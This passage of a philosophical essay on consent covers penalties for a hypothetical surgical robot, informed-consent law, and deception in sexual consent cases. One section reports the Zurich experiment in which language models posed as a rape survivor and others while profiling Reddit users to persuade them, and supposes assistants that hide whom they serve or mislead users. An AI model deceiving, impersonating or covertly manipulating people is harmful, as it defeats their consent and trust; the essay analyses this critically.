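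Making the ranking relative to the agent does not help if the robot itself would commit the other five violations. Suppose a software fault will make it cut five patients without asking next week, and it can expose the fault only by cutting one patient without asking today. All six violations would be its own, so the score is again −100 for cutting today and −500 for refraining. If cutting today's patient is still wrong, the ranking must also be relative to time, giving today's violation more weight than next week's. Schroeder observes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that a rule that forbids lying even to prevent one's own future lies needs the same kind of weighting. He thinks a critic could reasonably find such differences in value hard to believe.

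Intuitions about one's own future violations are less uniform. Portmore discusses Joe, who has promised to help three friends move house but can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. Most people think he should break his promise to Mark, although he shouldn't do so merely to help someone else keep two promises. This fits a ranking that is relative to the agent but neutral about time. Frances Kamm's example of a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people seems to conflict with such a ranking. He may not shoot a sixth person and use the body to smother the bomb, even though he would then have killed one person instead of five.

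Portmore replies that the bomber has already treated the five as mere means, and that shooting the sixth would treat one more person that way. He also doubts that anyone can construct a clean case in which the present and future violations are equally free. In the robot's case, the fault would cause next week's cuts, whereas the robot would choose today's. The argument for time-relativity is therefore weaker than the argument for agent-relativity, though a rule that forbids cutting today's patient in every such case does need time-relativity.

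Some philosophers try to keep one ranking for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, N. R. Howard (2022) suggests distinguishing outcomes by how they appear to the agent as well as by what happens in them. On a natural reading, "I cut without consent" and "that robot cuts without consent" would be different outcomes even if they described the same event, and everyone could rank the first below the second. The outcomes, rather than the ranking, would then be relative to the agent.

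Dougherty and Kieran Setiya instead propose that everyone should regard a violation committed to prevent other violations as especially bad. If such a violation scores −600, cutting one patient to save five from unconsented surgery is worse than refraining, which scores −500. Portmore objects that this gives the wrong answer about Joe, who would be breaking one promise to avoid breaking two. A score of −600 is also too mild when there are many violations to prevent. With seven, refraining would score −700, so the robot should cut.

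### How large the penalty should be

The same problem arises with ordinary benefits. A penalty of 100 stops the robot from cutting without consent only if the benefit is below 100. If the benefit is 101, cutting scores 1 and leaving the patient alone scores 0, so the robot cuts. Any larger finite penalty also fails once the benefit exceeds it.

Suppose the designer makes the penalty infinite instead. The robot can never be certain that it has permission, because it might have misheard the patient or she might have confused two procedures. If there is one chance in a billion that she has not consented, the expected score for operating is 10 − (0.000000001 × ∞), which is −∞. The robot will refuse to operate on willing patients whenever it has an alternative with no risk of a violation. If every option carries some risk, they all score −∞ and the robot has no basis for choosing. An infinite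 penalty also violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble that includes a violation, however unlikely, can be as good as leaving the patient alone.

Finite penalties deal with risk more sensibly. If *q* is the probability that consent is missing, the expected score for operating is 10 − 100*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 0.1. So a robot with a penalty of 100 would operate when it was more than 90 percent sure it had permission. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would require it to be more than 99.9 percent sure. But the penalty also determines how large a benefit must be to override a refusal, and a designer may want to set the two thresholds separately.

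Many people think a large enough benefit can justify acting without consent, as when someone takes a mug to save a life. Portmore considers a constraint with such an exception. It prohibits taking more than an *n* chance of murdering someone unless the act saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives. The constraint would allow spinning a wheel that has a 0.5 chance of killing a bystander only if doing so saved at least 500 lives. A finite penalty for murder equal to the value of 1,000 lives would give almost the same result.

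Adding up small benefits is harder to defend. Portmore imagines giving Juan a severe headache against his will so that several other people avoid mild ones. On his account, this treats Juan as a mere means, because Juan has not consented and can reasonably refuse when nobody else has as much at stake. He can't reasonably refuse if the others would otherwise be killed. Whether he can reasonably refuse depends on how much each person stands to lose, so a total of 101 made up of many tiny gains should not outweigh a refusal. A utility function could copy this by comparing Juan's loss with the largest loss anyone else would suffer, instead of with the total.

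Another option is to take the rule out of the utility function. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) gives a learning agent a reward for its mission and a separate logical constraint on how it may carry that mission out. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint, although it may settle on one that is only better than similar policies. A constraint for the surgical robot might require that, with probability at least 0.99, it never cuts unless the record shows "granted". Policies that break the constraint are then ruled out whatever their benefits, but a one-in-a-billion risk of cutting without that record doesn't stop the robot from working.

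The 0.99 threshold is still a choice. Makarova and Abbas admit that such thresholds can look arbitrary, and say that engineers often derive them from the failure rates of a system's components. A maximizing robot may also use the remaining 1 percent for the violations that gain it the most.

A constraint on a whole policy can also reverse the robot's preference between two policies. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of a violation. Under policy A, the robot always asks carefully, earns 10 and has no risk of a violation. Under policy B, it hurries, earns 12 and has a 2 percent chance of a violation, so the limit excludes B and the robot prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot operates. A is then worth 5 on average and B is worth 6, and B's overall chance of a violation falls to 1 percent, which meets the limit, so the robot prefers B. Bowling and colleagues describe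 a similar reversal, which violates the independence axiom. If the toss leads the robot to operate, the patient faces the 2 percent risk that the designer meant to rule out. Applying the limit at each decision, in light of what has already happened, would avoid this.

A separate constraint of this kind seems better for consent than a single large penalty. It prevents small benefits from outweighing a refusal, and the designer can make exceptions for emergencies.

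### Matching the verdicts and explaining them

Campbell Brown argues that a utility function can't match some moral theories, such as those that allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. For example, if a patient withdraws consent halfway through an operation, someone might think it wrong to carry on without her permission and also wrong to leave the wound open. But if the best available outcome is always permissible, at least one option must be permissible under any transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes.

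Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson would allow the ranking to run in a circle, so that every outcome has another above it and every act is wrong. Brown rejects circular rankings, and a utility function can't produce one, since three numbers can't each be larger than the next in a circle. A designer could call every option with a negative score wrong, but would then have to give up the principle that the best option is always permissible. The objection probably matters less for a robot, which has to do something in a dilemma and can still choose the least bad option.

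A utility function may match every verdict without explaining any of them. Paul Hurley argues that just as a deontological theory, one based on duties, can be recast as a consequentialist one, a consequentialist theory can be recast as a deontological one. A utilitarian could agree that acts are right when they respect humanity, and add that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes happiness. If he is right, a ranking that reproduces the rule of consent is no evidence that the rule is about outcomes.

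Dreier can accept this, because he thinks the two versions are the same theory. But Schroeder points out that theories with the same verdicts can give different reasons for them. On one theory, cutting a patient without consent is wrong because it produces a worse outcome, and on another it is wrong because it fails to respect the patient. This is a real disagreement, and Dreier offers little more than a hunch that only verdicts matter.

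Robert Nozick dismissed rankings built to reproduce a rule as gimmicks. Someone who uses a ranking only as a tool can agree, but Sen and Portmore need a reason for the ranking that doesn't just repeat the rule. Special responsibility for one's own acts is a plausible candidate. A related objection is that using such a ranking to explain the rule gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. Similarly, an outcome in which the robot cuts without permission seems to rank low because the robot has wronged the patient.

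Christopher Howard (not N. R. Howard) adds that an agent-relative ranking bases the rule on a self-indulgent wish to keep one's hands clean. Portmore answers with an example in which you have poisoned Valentino, and Yasmin has poisoned Vladimir and Vasily. You have enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. Someone who cared only about clean hands would save Valentino, to avoid becoming a murderer. Under Portmore's theory, you can be required to save the two, because the theory gives priority to not treating people as mere means, and you have already treated Valentino that way. On his view, the value of persons requires us to respect them, respect requires certain preferences, and those preferences determine which acts are right. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it also makes the ranking only an intermediate step in an explanation that rests on what we owe the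 patient.

A single score can also hide why an act is wrong. Schroeder describes "better-but-wrong" acts, such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes, which are wrong even though their results are better than those of any permissible alternative. If one number combines the benefit and the violation, such an act looks the same as one that is wrong because it does too little good. The robot's −90 could describe a successful operation that nobody permitted, or a disastrous one that the patient agreed to. Only the first patient is owed an apology for the lack of consent. Keeping separate scores for benefits and violations would preserve the difference.

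The explanation matters in practice when a new case arises. Suppose a patient says yes to the robot because she thinks a human surgeon is controlling it. The score of −90 for cutting without consent doesn't settle whether her yes should change the record to "granted". A designer who thinks the rule exists to give patients control over their bodies can at least ask whether her mistake took that control away.

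## What the consenting person must know

A patient may agree to robotic surgery in the mistaken belief that a human surgeon will control the robot. She knows what will happen to her body, but not who will do it. Whether her mistake matters depends on what people have to know before they agree to something, and on how much of it the person asking for consent has to tell them. Medicine has the most detailed rules on both.

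Doctors once felt free to tell patients very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes an ancient Greek text that told physicians to conceal most things from their patients. This began to change in research. In 1947, the American judges who had tried Nazi doctors for experimenting on prisoners issued the Nuremberg Code, which made voluntary consent essential. It also required subjects to know and comprehend an experiment's nature, duration, purpose and foreseeable hazards. Later guidelines lengthened the list. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, includes funding sources, conflicts of interest and the researcher's institutional affiliations. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences list 26 items of information that researchers must provide, plus nine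 for particular contexts.

Informed consent also became the rule for ordinary treatment during the twentieth century. A patient whose doctor doesn't obtain it may be able to sue for negligence or battery.

A refusal doesn't have to be informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His doctors still must not strap him to the bed and operate. This makes sense if consent is a power to change people's duties. A refusal leaves those duties as they were, so it doesn't have to meet the conditions for changing them.

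### What the consent-seeker has to disclose

Under the professional standard, a doctor has to tell patients what responsible doctors would usually tell them. English courts took this standard from *Bolam*, a 1957 negligence case. Doctors find it easy to follow, but if the whole profession doesn't mention a risk, patients have no grounds to complain that they weren't told about it.

The best-known alternative comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. Jerry Canterbury, aged 19, had an operation for back pain. His surgeon had not told him about a roughly 1 percent risk of paralysis, and Canterbury became paralysed after falling from his hospital bed the next day. The court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. It did not want cases to depend on what injured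 patients later claimed they would have decided, since hindsight would affect their answers.

A particular patient may still care about different things than a reasonable patient would. The UK Supreme Court addressed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would catch during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought serious harm to the baby was unlikely and expected that women who heard about the risk would choose a caesarean. The shoulders did catch, and the boy suffered severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and also whatever they know, or should know, that this particular patient would think significant.

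A standard that requires doctors to disclose whatever matters to the particular patient best fits the idea that the decision is hers, but doctors can't know everything that matters to each patient. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), suggest that researchers start with the facts most people would find relevant and then ask whether the person wants to know more. What a person needs to know also depends on local beliefs. Drawing blood is medically trivial, but where people fear that sorcerers use blood to do harm, a researcher may have to explain exactly what will happen to the sample.

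### Whether people have to understand what they hear

The research guidelines assume that subjects must understand everything researchers must disclose. Millum and Bromwich call this the standard view. If it is right, a great deal of consent is invalid.

Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed people who had recently joined cancer trials in the United States. Of the 207 who replied, 29 percent wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the trial's treatment to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. When asked whether joining the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment, 64 percent did not say yes. If valid consent required patients to know both facts, at most 31 percent could have given it. The patients answered after enrolling, so some may have understood when they consented and then forgotten.

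Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) avoided that problem by testing potential donors to a biobank. They first asked a panel of experts which facts donors had to understand for their consent to be valid, and required at least 70 percent of the panel to agree on each. A third of the potential donors failed to grasp all of these facts, even after reviewing them and retaking the test. The experts then saw this result, and on several of the facts they had called essential, more than 30 percent of them were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand the fact.

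A strict requirement would therefore have invalidated a third of the consents in the biobank study and more than two-thirds in the cancer trials. Few people could meet a requirement that covered all 26 items on the international list. These figures can't refute the standard view, because a common practice can still be wrong. Gutmann Koch (2024) takes the figures as a reason to make the law stricter, and would rather courts ask whether the patient understood than whether the doctor made sure of it.

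Millum and Bromwich reject the standard view because it implies the wrong answer in simpler cases. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) describe Diego, who has a sore neck. A friend offers to "crack" it, Diego agrees, and the friend innocently twists it too far. In a second version, an osteopath offers to do the same thing, knowing it is unsafe, and says nothing about the danger. Most people would say Diego's consent is valid with the friend but not with the osteopath. Yet Diego understands the same things in both versions, so his understanding can't explain the difference.

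Millum and Bromwich think the explanation is that the osteopath, by deciding what Diego gets to consider, controls a decision that belongs to Diego. Diego's friend can't do this, because the friend knows no more than Diego does. On their account, a consent-seeker must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the other person's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect her to mention it.

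Bromwich and Millum (2013) discuss the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where in 1963 researchers injected patients with cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. A wish to spare the patients worry would not have made this acceptable. Disclosing a fact in a misleading way is also unacceptable. Up to a third of people get a headache after a lumbar puncture, so a form that describes such headaches as rare and mild is deceptive. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls his decision just as surely as if she had said nothing.

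On this view, a person needs to understand little more than that he is giving consent and what he is consenting to. A patient who says yes because he mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about the traffic hasn't consented to having his blood drawn. But people can consent to something without knowing its risks or purpose, as when an owner lends her car without asking why the borrower needs it.

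In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty bases disclosure on a duty to help. If officials dig up hazardous waste and don't warn anyone, they can't excuse a pedestrian's injury by saying he chose to walk through the site. Likewise, a doctor who fails to tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile can't appeal to the patient's signature. The duty covers only what someone can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 could not have disclosed the dangers of radioactivity, but one who did so in 2000 should have.

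Dougherty also allows people to take responsibility for their own ignorance. Someone who ticks a box without reading reasonably short terms can't complain that nobody told her what they said. A patient who tries and fails to understand a side effect may still know roughly how likely and how bad it is, and accept it on that basis. But Dougherty thinks a person can sometimes be in too poor a position to consent even when the consent-seeker has done everything she could.

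This seems right when the stakes are high. Suppose a doctor explains three times that an operation will make a patient sterile, and the patient still plainly expects to have children afterwards. His yes hardly seems enough. Requiring him to understand this one fact is very different from requiring him to understand all 26 items on a list. DeGrazia and Millum would let researchers set a higher standard and turn away healthy volunteers who fail a quiz, since nobody has a right to be in a trial. Patients often do have a right to treatment, which the same quiz could deny them.

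### Deception about a deal-breaker

When someone obtains consent by lying, the consenting person has false beliefs and the liar is to blame for them. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts cancels the consent. They have mostly debated this about sex, where many people think small lies don't matter much. *Not What I Agreed To* compares lies about a partner's identity, a condom, an interest and a matter of taste, and notes that people naturally rank them in that order of seriousness. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, describes the "lenient view", on which lies about hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions are sleazy but far less serious than posing as someone's spouse.

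Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), argues that this view is false. Suppose Riya strongly disapproves of adultery, and Owen, who is married, tells her he is single. They have sex, which she would have refused if she had known. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
2. People waive only the rights that they intend to waive.
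3. Nobody intends to permit an encounter that has a deal-breaker, a feature that makes them opposed to consenting to it.
4. So Riya has not validly consented to the encounter that took place, which was with a married man.
5. So Owen has done something seriously wrong.

The argument applies even if the deal-breaker matters to no one else. If Owen would not sleep with anyone who disliked his favourite band, and Riya pretends to love it, she wrongs him in the same way.

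The second premise is plausible in ordinary cases. A customer who has her ears pierced doesn't intend to permit an unsterilized needle, even if she never thinks of the possibility. But Bromwich and Millum (2018) argue in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that Dougherty's use of the premise would invalidate far too much consent, because a deal-breaker can be present without any deception. Suppose Candace stores a pair of antique skis in Courtney's basement with Courtney's permission. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's view, Courtney's consent is invalid, though Candace has a full excuse.

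That excuse is harder to make on a first date, because two people who barely know each other can be fairly sure that at least one of them would object to something about the other, such as a past vote or a taste in television. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury must check that the patient can consent, even if it takes hours. If hidden deal-breakers also invalidate consent, new partners ought to spend at least an hour checking for them before having sex.

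Bromwich and Millum also think Dougherty can't distinguish violation from regret. Suppose Owen admits he is married, and Riya sleeps with him anyway, but feels so guilty afterwards that she would have refused had she known how it would feel. Her consent was valid, even though she now objects to a feature of the encounter. Conversely, if Owen lied and she later found she didn't mind, Dougherty's view would imply that her invalid consent became valid after the fact.

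The regret objection is weaker than the first-date objection. Dougherty could reply that deal-breakers depend on what Riya was opposed to when she said yes, so later changes in her attitude make no difference. Bromwich and Millum anticipate a reply like this and call it ad hoc, since people often consent on conditions about the future. But a condition about the future that she already had in mind is different from an attitude she acquires later.

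Their own account reaches Dougherty's conclusion by a different argument. Suppose Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him, or pretend to be collecting for child refugees, whom she knows he worries about. Either way, she controls a decision that is his to make. On this view, a lie invalidates consent when it conceals a fact that would have changed the person's answer and the liar has reason to think so. Courtney's permission to store the skis is valid because Candace knew no more about them than Courtney did. New partners don't have to search for deal-breakers, as long as they don't deceive each other about them.

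Manson (2017), in *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex*, defends the lenient view by treating deception as a matter of degree. A weak threat, such as a threat to stroke someone's hair, doesn't make consent involuntary, and he thinks a lie about a weak deal-breaker doesn't either. A deal-breaker is weak if the deceived person would not have minded the fact if things had been slightly different, and strong if they would have minded it in almost any circumstances. Most people's preferences about a lover's income or taste in music are weak.

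Bromwich and Millum reply that Riya lives in the actual world, where she did mind. Owen could hardly console her by pointing out that she might easily not have cared. They add that threats come in degrees because we ask how much pressure a person can reasonably resist, and we cannot ask that about a lie she cannot detect.

This reply succeeds against Manson's measure of strength. He could instead measure how much the hidden fact matters to the person, since a lie seems less bad when the fact would only just have changed her decision. But her consent would still be invalid, because she would have said no had she known it.

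The premise that sex without valid consent is always seriously wrong may be the easiest to give up. David Boonin suggests that some non-consensual sex is only a minor wrong, because it does little harm. Dougherty himself separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is when he discusses Sid and Sara, the shy couple who never tell each other that they are willing. He could apply that distinction here and say that a lie about a favourite band cancels consent but is much less bad than impersonation. This would preserve much of the lenient view, though the law would need another way to decide which lies to punish.

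### Duties first or awareness first

In *Deception and Consent*, a later handbook chapter, Dougherty sorts these theories into two groups. Duty-first theories start with the duties the consent-seeker owes the other person, such as not lying about certain things, and treat consent as invalid if it results from a breach of those duties. Bromwich and Millum's theory of control is one example. Awareness-first theories, such as Dougherty's earlier one, start with what the consenting person must be aware of and derive the seeker's duties from that.

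The two kinds of theory can disagree when a third party tells the lie. Suppose Owen's brother falsely tells Riya that Owen is divorced, and Owen doesn't know she believes it. Under a duty-first theory, her consent can be valid because Owen has done nothing wrong. Under an awareness-first theory that requires her to know he is married, her consent is invalid, though Owen can still be blameless. Many people find it odd that an innocent mistake and a deliberate lie should affect consent in the same way.

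Anyone who holds a duty-first theory has to explain which lies break the important duties. Dougherty notes that someone selling a car may mislead a buyer about the lowest price she would accept, but the buyer may not pay with counterfeit money. He doubts that any simple rule separates acceptable from unacceptable deception across all such exchanges.

Dougherty points out that we can use more than one approach. Awareness matters most for what the act is and who will do it, since nobody can permit an act without some idea of both. For risks, motives and other background facts, the duty-first approach gives more plausible verdicts.

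### When the consent-seeker is an AI system

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where about 3.8 million members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. In some, the model posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some, another model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had posted the opinion, based on their earlier posts.

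Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In the researchers' draft report, personalised AI comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, which suggests that the personal information made little difference. Comments from a model trained on the forum's successful arguments earned one 9 percent of the time, against 3 percent for human commenters. The draft never went through peer review, and the human figure came from the forum's ordinary commenters rather than a randomly assigned group.

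The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Their rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. The university's ethics committee had also advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the study would not have worked if users had known. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

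The users had not consented to being research subjects. They didn't know that anyone wanted their consent, so they lacked even the minimal understanding that Millum and Bromwich require. The researchers nevertheless told the user-profiling model that these people had given informed consent, as if setting the surgical robot's consent record to "granted" by hand.

DeGrazia and Millum accept that researchers may observe people in public places without asking. But the Zurich team also tried to change what people believed, so the fact that the posts were public doesn't show that consent was unnecessary.

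The users had at least invited strangers to argue with them, but it is unclear whether that invitation extended to AI systems. The researchers knew that a model had written the comments. The forum's rule gave them reason to think that this mattered to users, and gave users reason to expect to be told. This met all three of Millum and Bromwich's conditions for a duty to disclose. Whether the researchers' silence invalidated a particular user's invitation depends on whether that user would have refused to debate an AI, and nobody asked the users if they would have.

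Whether people must know that they are dealing with an AI depends partly on what it will do. If the AI will perform the act, its role is part of what they are consenting to. A patient who agrees to let a surgeon operate with a robot has not agreed to let the robot operate alone, even if nobody meant to mislead her. If an AI only asks the questions and a human surgeon operates, the AI's involvement is a background fact, and the duty to disclose it depends on what the patient would expect. People would probably assume that a voice on the phone was human, but they might not assume this about a chat window on a bank's website. If a person asks whether the system is human and it claims to be, their consent is invalid if the truth would have changed their decision and the system or its operator had reason to think so.

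The question of whom the system serves also has two parts. When an assistant asks, "May I look at your medical records?", the user has to know whether she is giving access to the assistant, the company that runs it or an insurer, because consent gives permission only to particular parties. She may also need to know who profits from her answer, for the same reason that research subjects need to know about funding and conflicts of interest. Dougherty describes Ana Margarita Martinez, a Cuban dissident in Florida whose husband turned out to be a spy for the Cuban government and had misled her about his allegiance and motives. An assistant that presents itself as the user's own while steering her towards whatever earns its operator money misleads her in a similar way, though on a much smaller scale.

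A system's training objective is harder to disclose. If a company trained an assistant by rewarding it for getting people to agree, most users would find this relevant, and few would expect it of an assistant that claims to give advice. But the duty Millum and Bromwich describe covers only what the consent-seeker knows, and a system may lack reliable information about its own training. The company has that information, and Dougherty allows an institution to disclose it on behalf of whoever is asking for consent.

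A company might also avoid finding out what its training has produced. Millum and Bromwich hold that a negligently ignorant researcher has not controlled her subject's decision, though they still criticise her. Applied to AI, this view would reward companies for not testing their systems. Dougherty's duty suits AI better because it includes what the consent-seeker can reasonably be expected to know. If careful testing still leaves the system's aims uncertain, the company can tell users so, as researchers do when a drug may have unknown risks.

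An AI system that knows a great deal about a person would have to tell her more. Doctors can say they don't know what a patient cares about, but a system that has inferred a person's politics and worries from years of her messages often can't. It would also have to tell her more if it knew what she failed to understand. Millum and Bromwich argue that researchers who keep using forms they know to be confusing, when clearer ones are available, risk exercising the kind of control that invalidates consent. A company that knows from its records that most users misread a request would be in the same position if it kept asking in the same words.

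## When the law says deception cancels consent

On Dougherty's early theory, a man who persuades a woman to have sex with him by falsely claiming to be single may lack her valid consent, but English and North American courts would not normally convict him of rape. They have traditionally held that fraud about the nature of an act ("fraud in the factum") cancels consent to it, while fraud about the reasons for agreeing ("fraud in the inducement") usually does not.

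In the English case *R v Williams* (1923), a choirmaster had sexual intercourse with a pupil who believed his claim that it was a procedure to improve her breathing. She did not realise that it was sex, and the court upheld his conviction for rape. In *Boro v Superior Court* (1985), a Californian woman also thought she was getting medical treatment, but she knew that it was sex. A man posing as a doctor had told her by phone that she had a deadly disease, curable by costly surgery or by sex with a donor injected with a serum. He then turned up as the donor. The court held that this was not rape, because he had deceived her only about why she needed to have sex. California's legislature soon made frauds of this kind a separate crime.

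The High Court's judgment in *Monica v DPP* (2018) traces the English rule back to the nineteenth century. In *R v Clarence* (1888), judges held by nine votes to four that a man who had not told his wife he had gonorrhoea had not committed an offence against her. Under the leading judgments, fraud cancels consent only if it is about the nature of the act or the identity of the person doing it. The judges feared that a broader rule would make bigamists and seducers guilty of rape, and would raise "very subtle metaphysical questions".

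The narrow rule raises such questions too, because it depends on how we describe the act. As Dougherty points out, if the act is "sex with a married man", then a husband who pretends to be single has lied about the act itself. In *R v Dee* (1884), an Irish court convicted a man who had impersonated a woman's husband, reasoning that she had consented to marital intercourse but not to adultery. The same reasoning could apply to a bigamist's second wife, but English courts have never treated bigamists as rapists.

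### English law since 2003

Parliament put the two old categories into section 76 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. A court must find that there was no consent if the defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or obtained her consent by impersonating someone she knew personally. Defendants can't rebut this presumption, so judges apply it narrowly.

Judges deal with other lies under section 74, which defines consent as agreeing by choice, with the freedom and capacity to make that choice. The definition doesn't mention deception. In 2011 the High Court applied it when Sweden sought the extradition of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. A woman said she had agreed to sex only if he wore a condom, and that he had not worn one or had removed it. The court held that a jury could find she had not consented if her allegation was true. It did not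 decide whether the allegation was true.

In *R(F) v DPP* (2013), a wife had agreed to sex on condition that her husband withdrew before ejaculating. He didn't, and she became pregnant. The High Court quashed a decision not to prosecute him, holding that he had deprived her of choice about the crucial feature on which her consent was based. In *McNally v R* (2013), the defendant had pretended to be a boy in a relationship with another teenage girl. The Court of Appeal accepted that the physical acts would have been the same with a boy, but thought that, as a matter of common sense, their sexual nature was different. It added that a lie about wealth would obviously not be enough to cancel consent.

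"Monica", an environmental activist, tried to extend these decisions. For several months in 1997 she had a relationship with a fellow protester, "Jim Sutton", who was really Andrew Boyling, an undercover police officer. She learned this from the media in 2011 and said she would never have gone near him had she known. Her lawyer proposed that a lie should cancel consent if it was objectively serious and the deceived person regarded its subject as fundamental to her decision.

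The High Court rejected this test and upheld the decision not to prosecute Boyling. It held that a lie can cancel consent only if it is closely connected to the sexual act, rather than to the broad circumstances surrounding it. A lie with that connection can be so fundamental that courts can treat it as impersonation, and the judges thought *McNally* could be understood this way. They thought only Parliament could extend the law further. On Monica's test, almost every bigamist would be guilty of rape, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, while the maximum for bigamy is seven years.

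The Court of Appeal applied the close-connection test in *R v Lawrance* (2020). Jason Lawrance repeatedly assured a woman that he had had a vasectomy, and she agreed to sex without a condom. The next morning he admitted in a message that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had an abortion. A jury convicted him of rape, but the court quashed those convictions. It reasoned that she had agreed to every physical part of what happened and that he had deceived her only about its risks and consequences.

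### Whether the test sorts the cases consistently

In the Court of Appeal's *R v BVA* (2025), a woman accepted that she might have allowed her partner to touch her sexually while she slept. She had not agreed to be filmed, and said she would have refused the touching had she known he would film it. The court upheld his sexual assault conviction because the filming was closely enough connected to the touching, according to Solicitors Journal's *R v BVA*. The ruling makes the pattern of English decisions hard to explain.

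| What the complainant did not know | Did it change the physical contact? | Could it cancel consent? |
|---|---|---|
| He was not using a condom (*Assange*) | Yes | Yes |
| He would not withdraw (*R(F)*) | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant was not a boy (*McNally*) | No | Yes |
| He was filming (*BVA*) | No | Yes |
| He was fertile (*Lawrance*) | No | No |
| He had HIV (*R v B*, 2006) | No | No |
| He was an undercover officer (*Monica*) | No | No |

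If physical contact were decisive, *McNally* and *BVA* should have gone the other way. If risks to health were decisive, the lie about the vasectomy should have cancelled consent. The trial judge in *BVA* thought filming mattered because it turned something private and fleeting into something permanent that others might see. But a permanent record is a consequence of the touching much as pregnancy is a consequence of sex, and pregnancy seems more closely connected to sex than filming does. Krebs (2020), in *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*, objects that the law can now depend on whether a contraceptive method blocks ejaculate or only sperm.

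The decision in *R v B* is easier to defend than it looks. The judges held that a man who doesn't disclose HIV still has his partner's consent to sex, but not her consent to infection. She has two claims and waives only one, so he can be guilty of harming her if he infects her, though not of rape. The same approach would have helped the woman in *Lawrance* only if the law counted an unwanted pregnancy as a harm that a person can be guilty of causing.

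In 2026 the High Court admitted that the decisions are difficult to reconcile. The charity Sex Matters had challenged guidance from the CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales. The guidance left open whether deception about gender identity can cancel consent. Solicitors Journal's *Sex Matters v DPP* reports that the judges dismissed the challenge and declined to lay down a firm rule while the law was so uncertain. They thought the Supreme Court should consider the area. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, had called it "unsettled, incoherent, and unpredictable".

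The judges also doubted whether the test fits *R v Jheeta* (2007). Jheeta had posed as a police officer in text messages telling his girlfriend to have sex with him. His lies were about her situation, not the sexual act, yet the Court of Appeal upheld his rape convictions because the lies had put her under pressure.

### Canada's emphasis on harm

Canadian judges have given harm a much larger role. In *R v Cuerrier* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case of a man who had unprotected sex with two women without telling them he had HIV. It held that dishonesty cancels consent if it exposes the other person to a significant risk of serious bodily harm. In *R v Mabior* (2012), it explained that HIV poses such a risk when there is a realistic possibility of transmission, and that there is no such possibility if the person has a low viral load and uses a condom.

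In *R v Hutchinson* (2014), a man secretly pierced his condoms because he wanted his girlfriend to become pregnant. Most of the judges held that she had agreed to the sexual activity, but that his fraud cancelled her consent because it deprived her of protection against pregnancy. By that reasoning, Lawrance's lie would probably cancel consent in Canada, but Boyling's would not, because it created no comparable physical risk.

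The Canadian court reasoned differently in *R v Kirkpatrick* (2022), where a woman had insisted on a condom and the man did not wear one. By five votes to four, according to The Boston Globe's *Breaking agreement to use a condom is a sex crime* (2022), the judges held that sex without a condom is a "fundamentally and qualitatively different physical act" from sex with one. She had therefore never agreed to what happened, and prosecutors did not have to prove a risk of harm. Together with *Hutchinson*, the ruling has the odd result that a woman who can't become pregnant has a complaint if her partner secretly leaves off the condom, but perhaps not if he secretly pierces it, unless there is also a serious risk of disease.

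Kirkpatrick's lawyer complained that the ruling makes consent resemble a contract signed days in advance. The lawyer confused a condition with a promise. The woman was free to refuse sex even with a condom. Her condition only limited what she permitted, as when an owner lends out a car on the condition that the borrower return it by six.

Stating such a condition can matter a great deal. In 2026 a New York appeals court dismissed a woman's claim against a man who had ejaculated inside her during consensual unprotected sex. According to Mondaq's *Second Department Holds Complaint Alleging "Nonconsensual Insemination" During Consensual Unprotected Intercourse Fails*, she had not alleged that her consent depended on his withdrawing. Requiring people to state their conditions is reasonable when the other person doesn't know what they object to, but it doesn't excuse someone who knows of the objection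 and keeps quiet.

### Contracts and medical treatment

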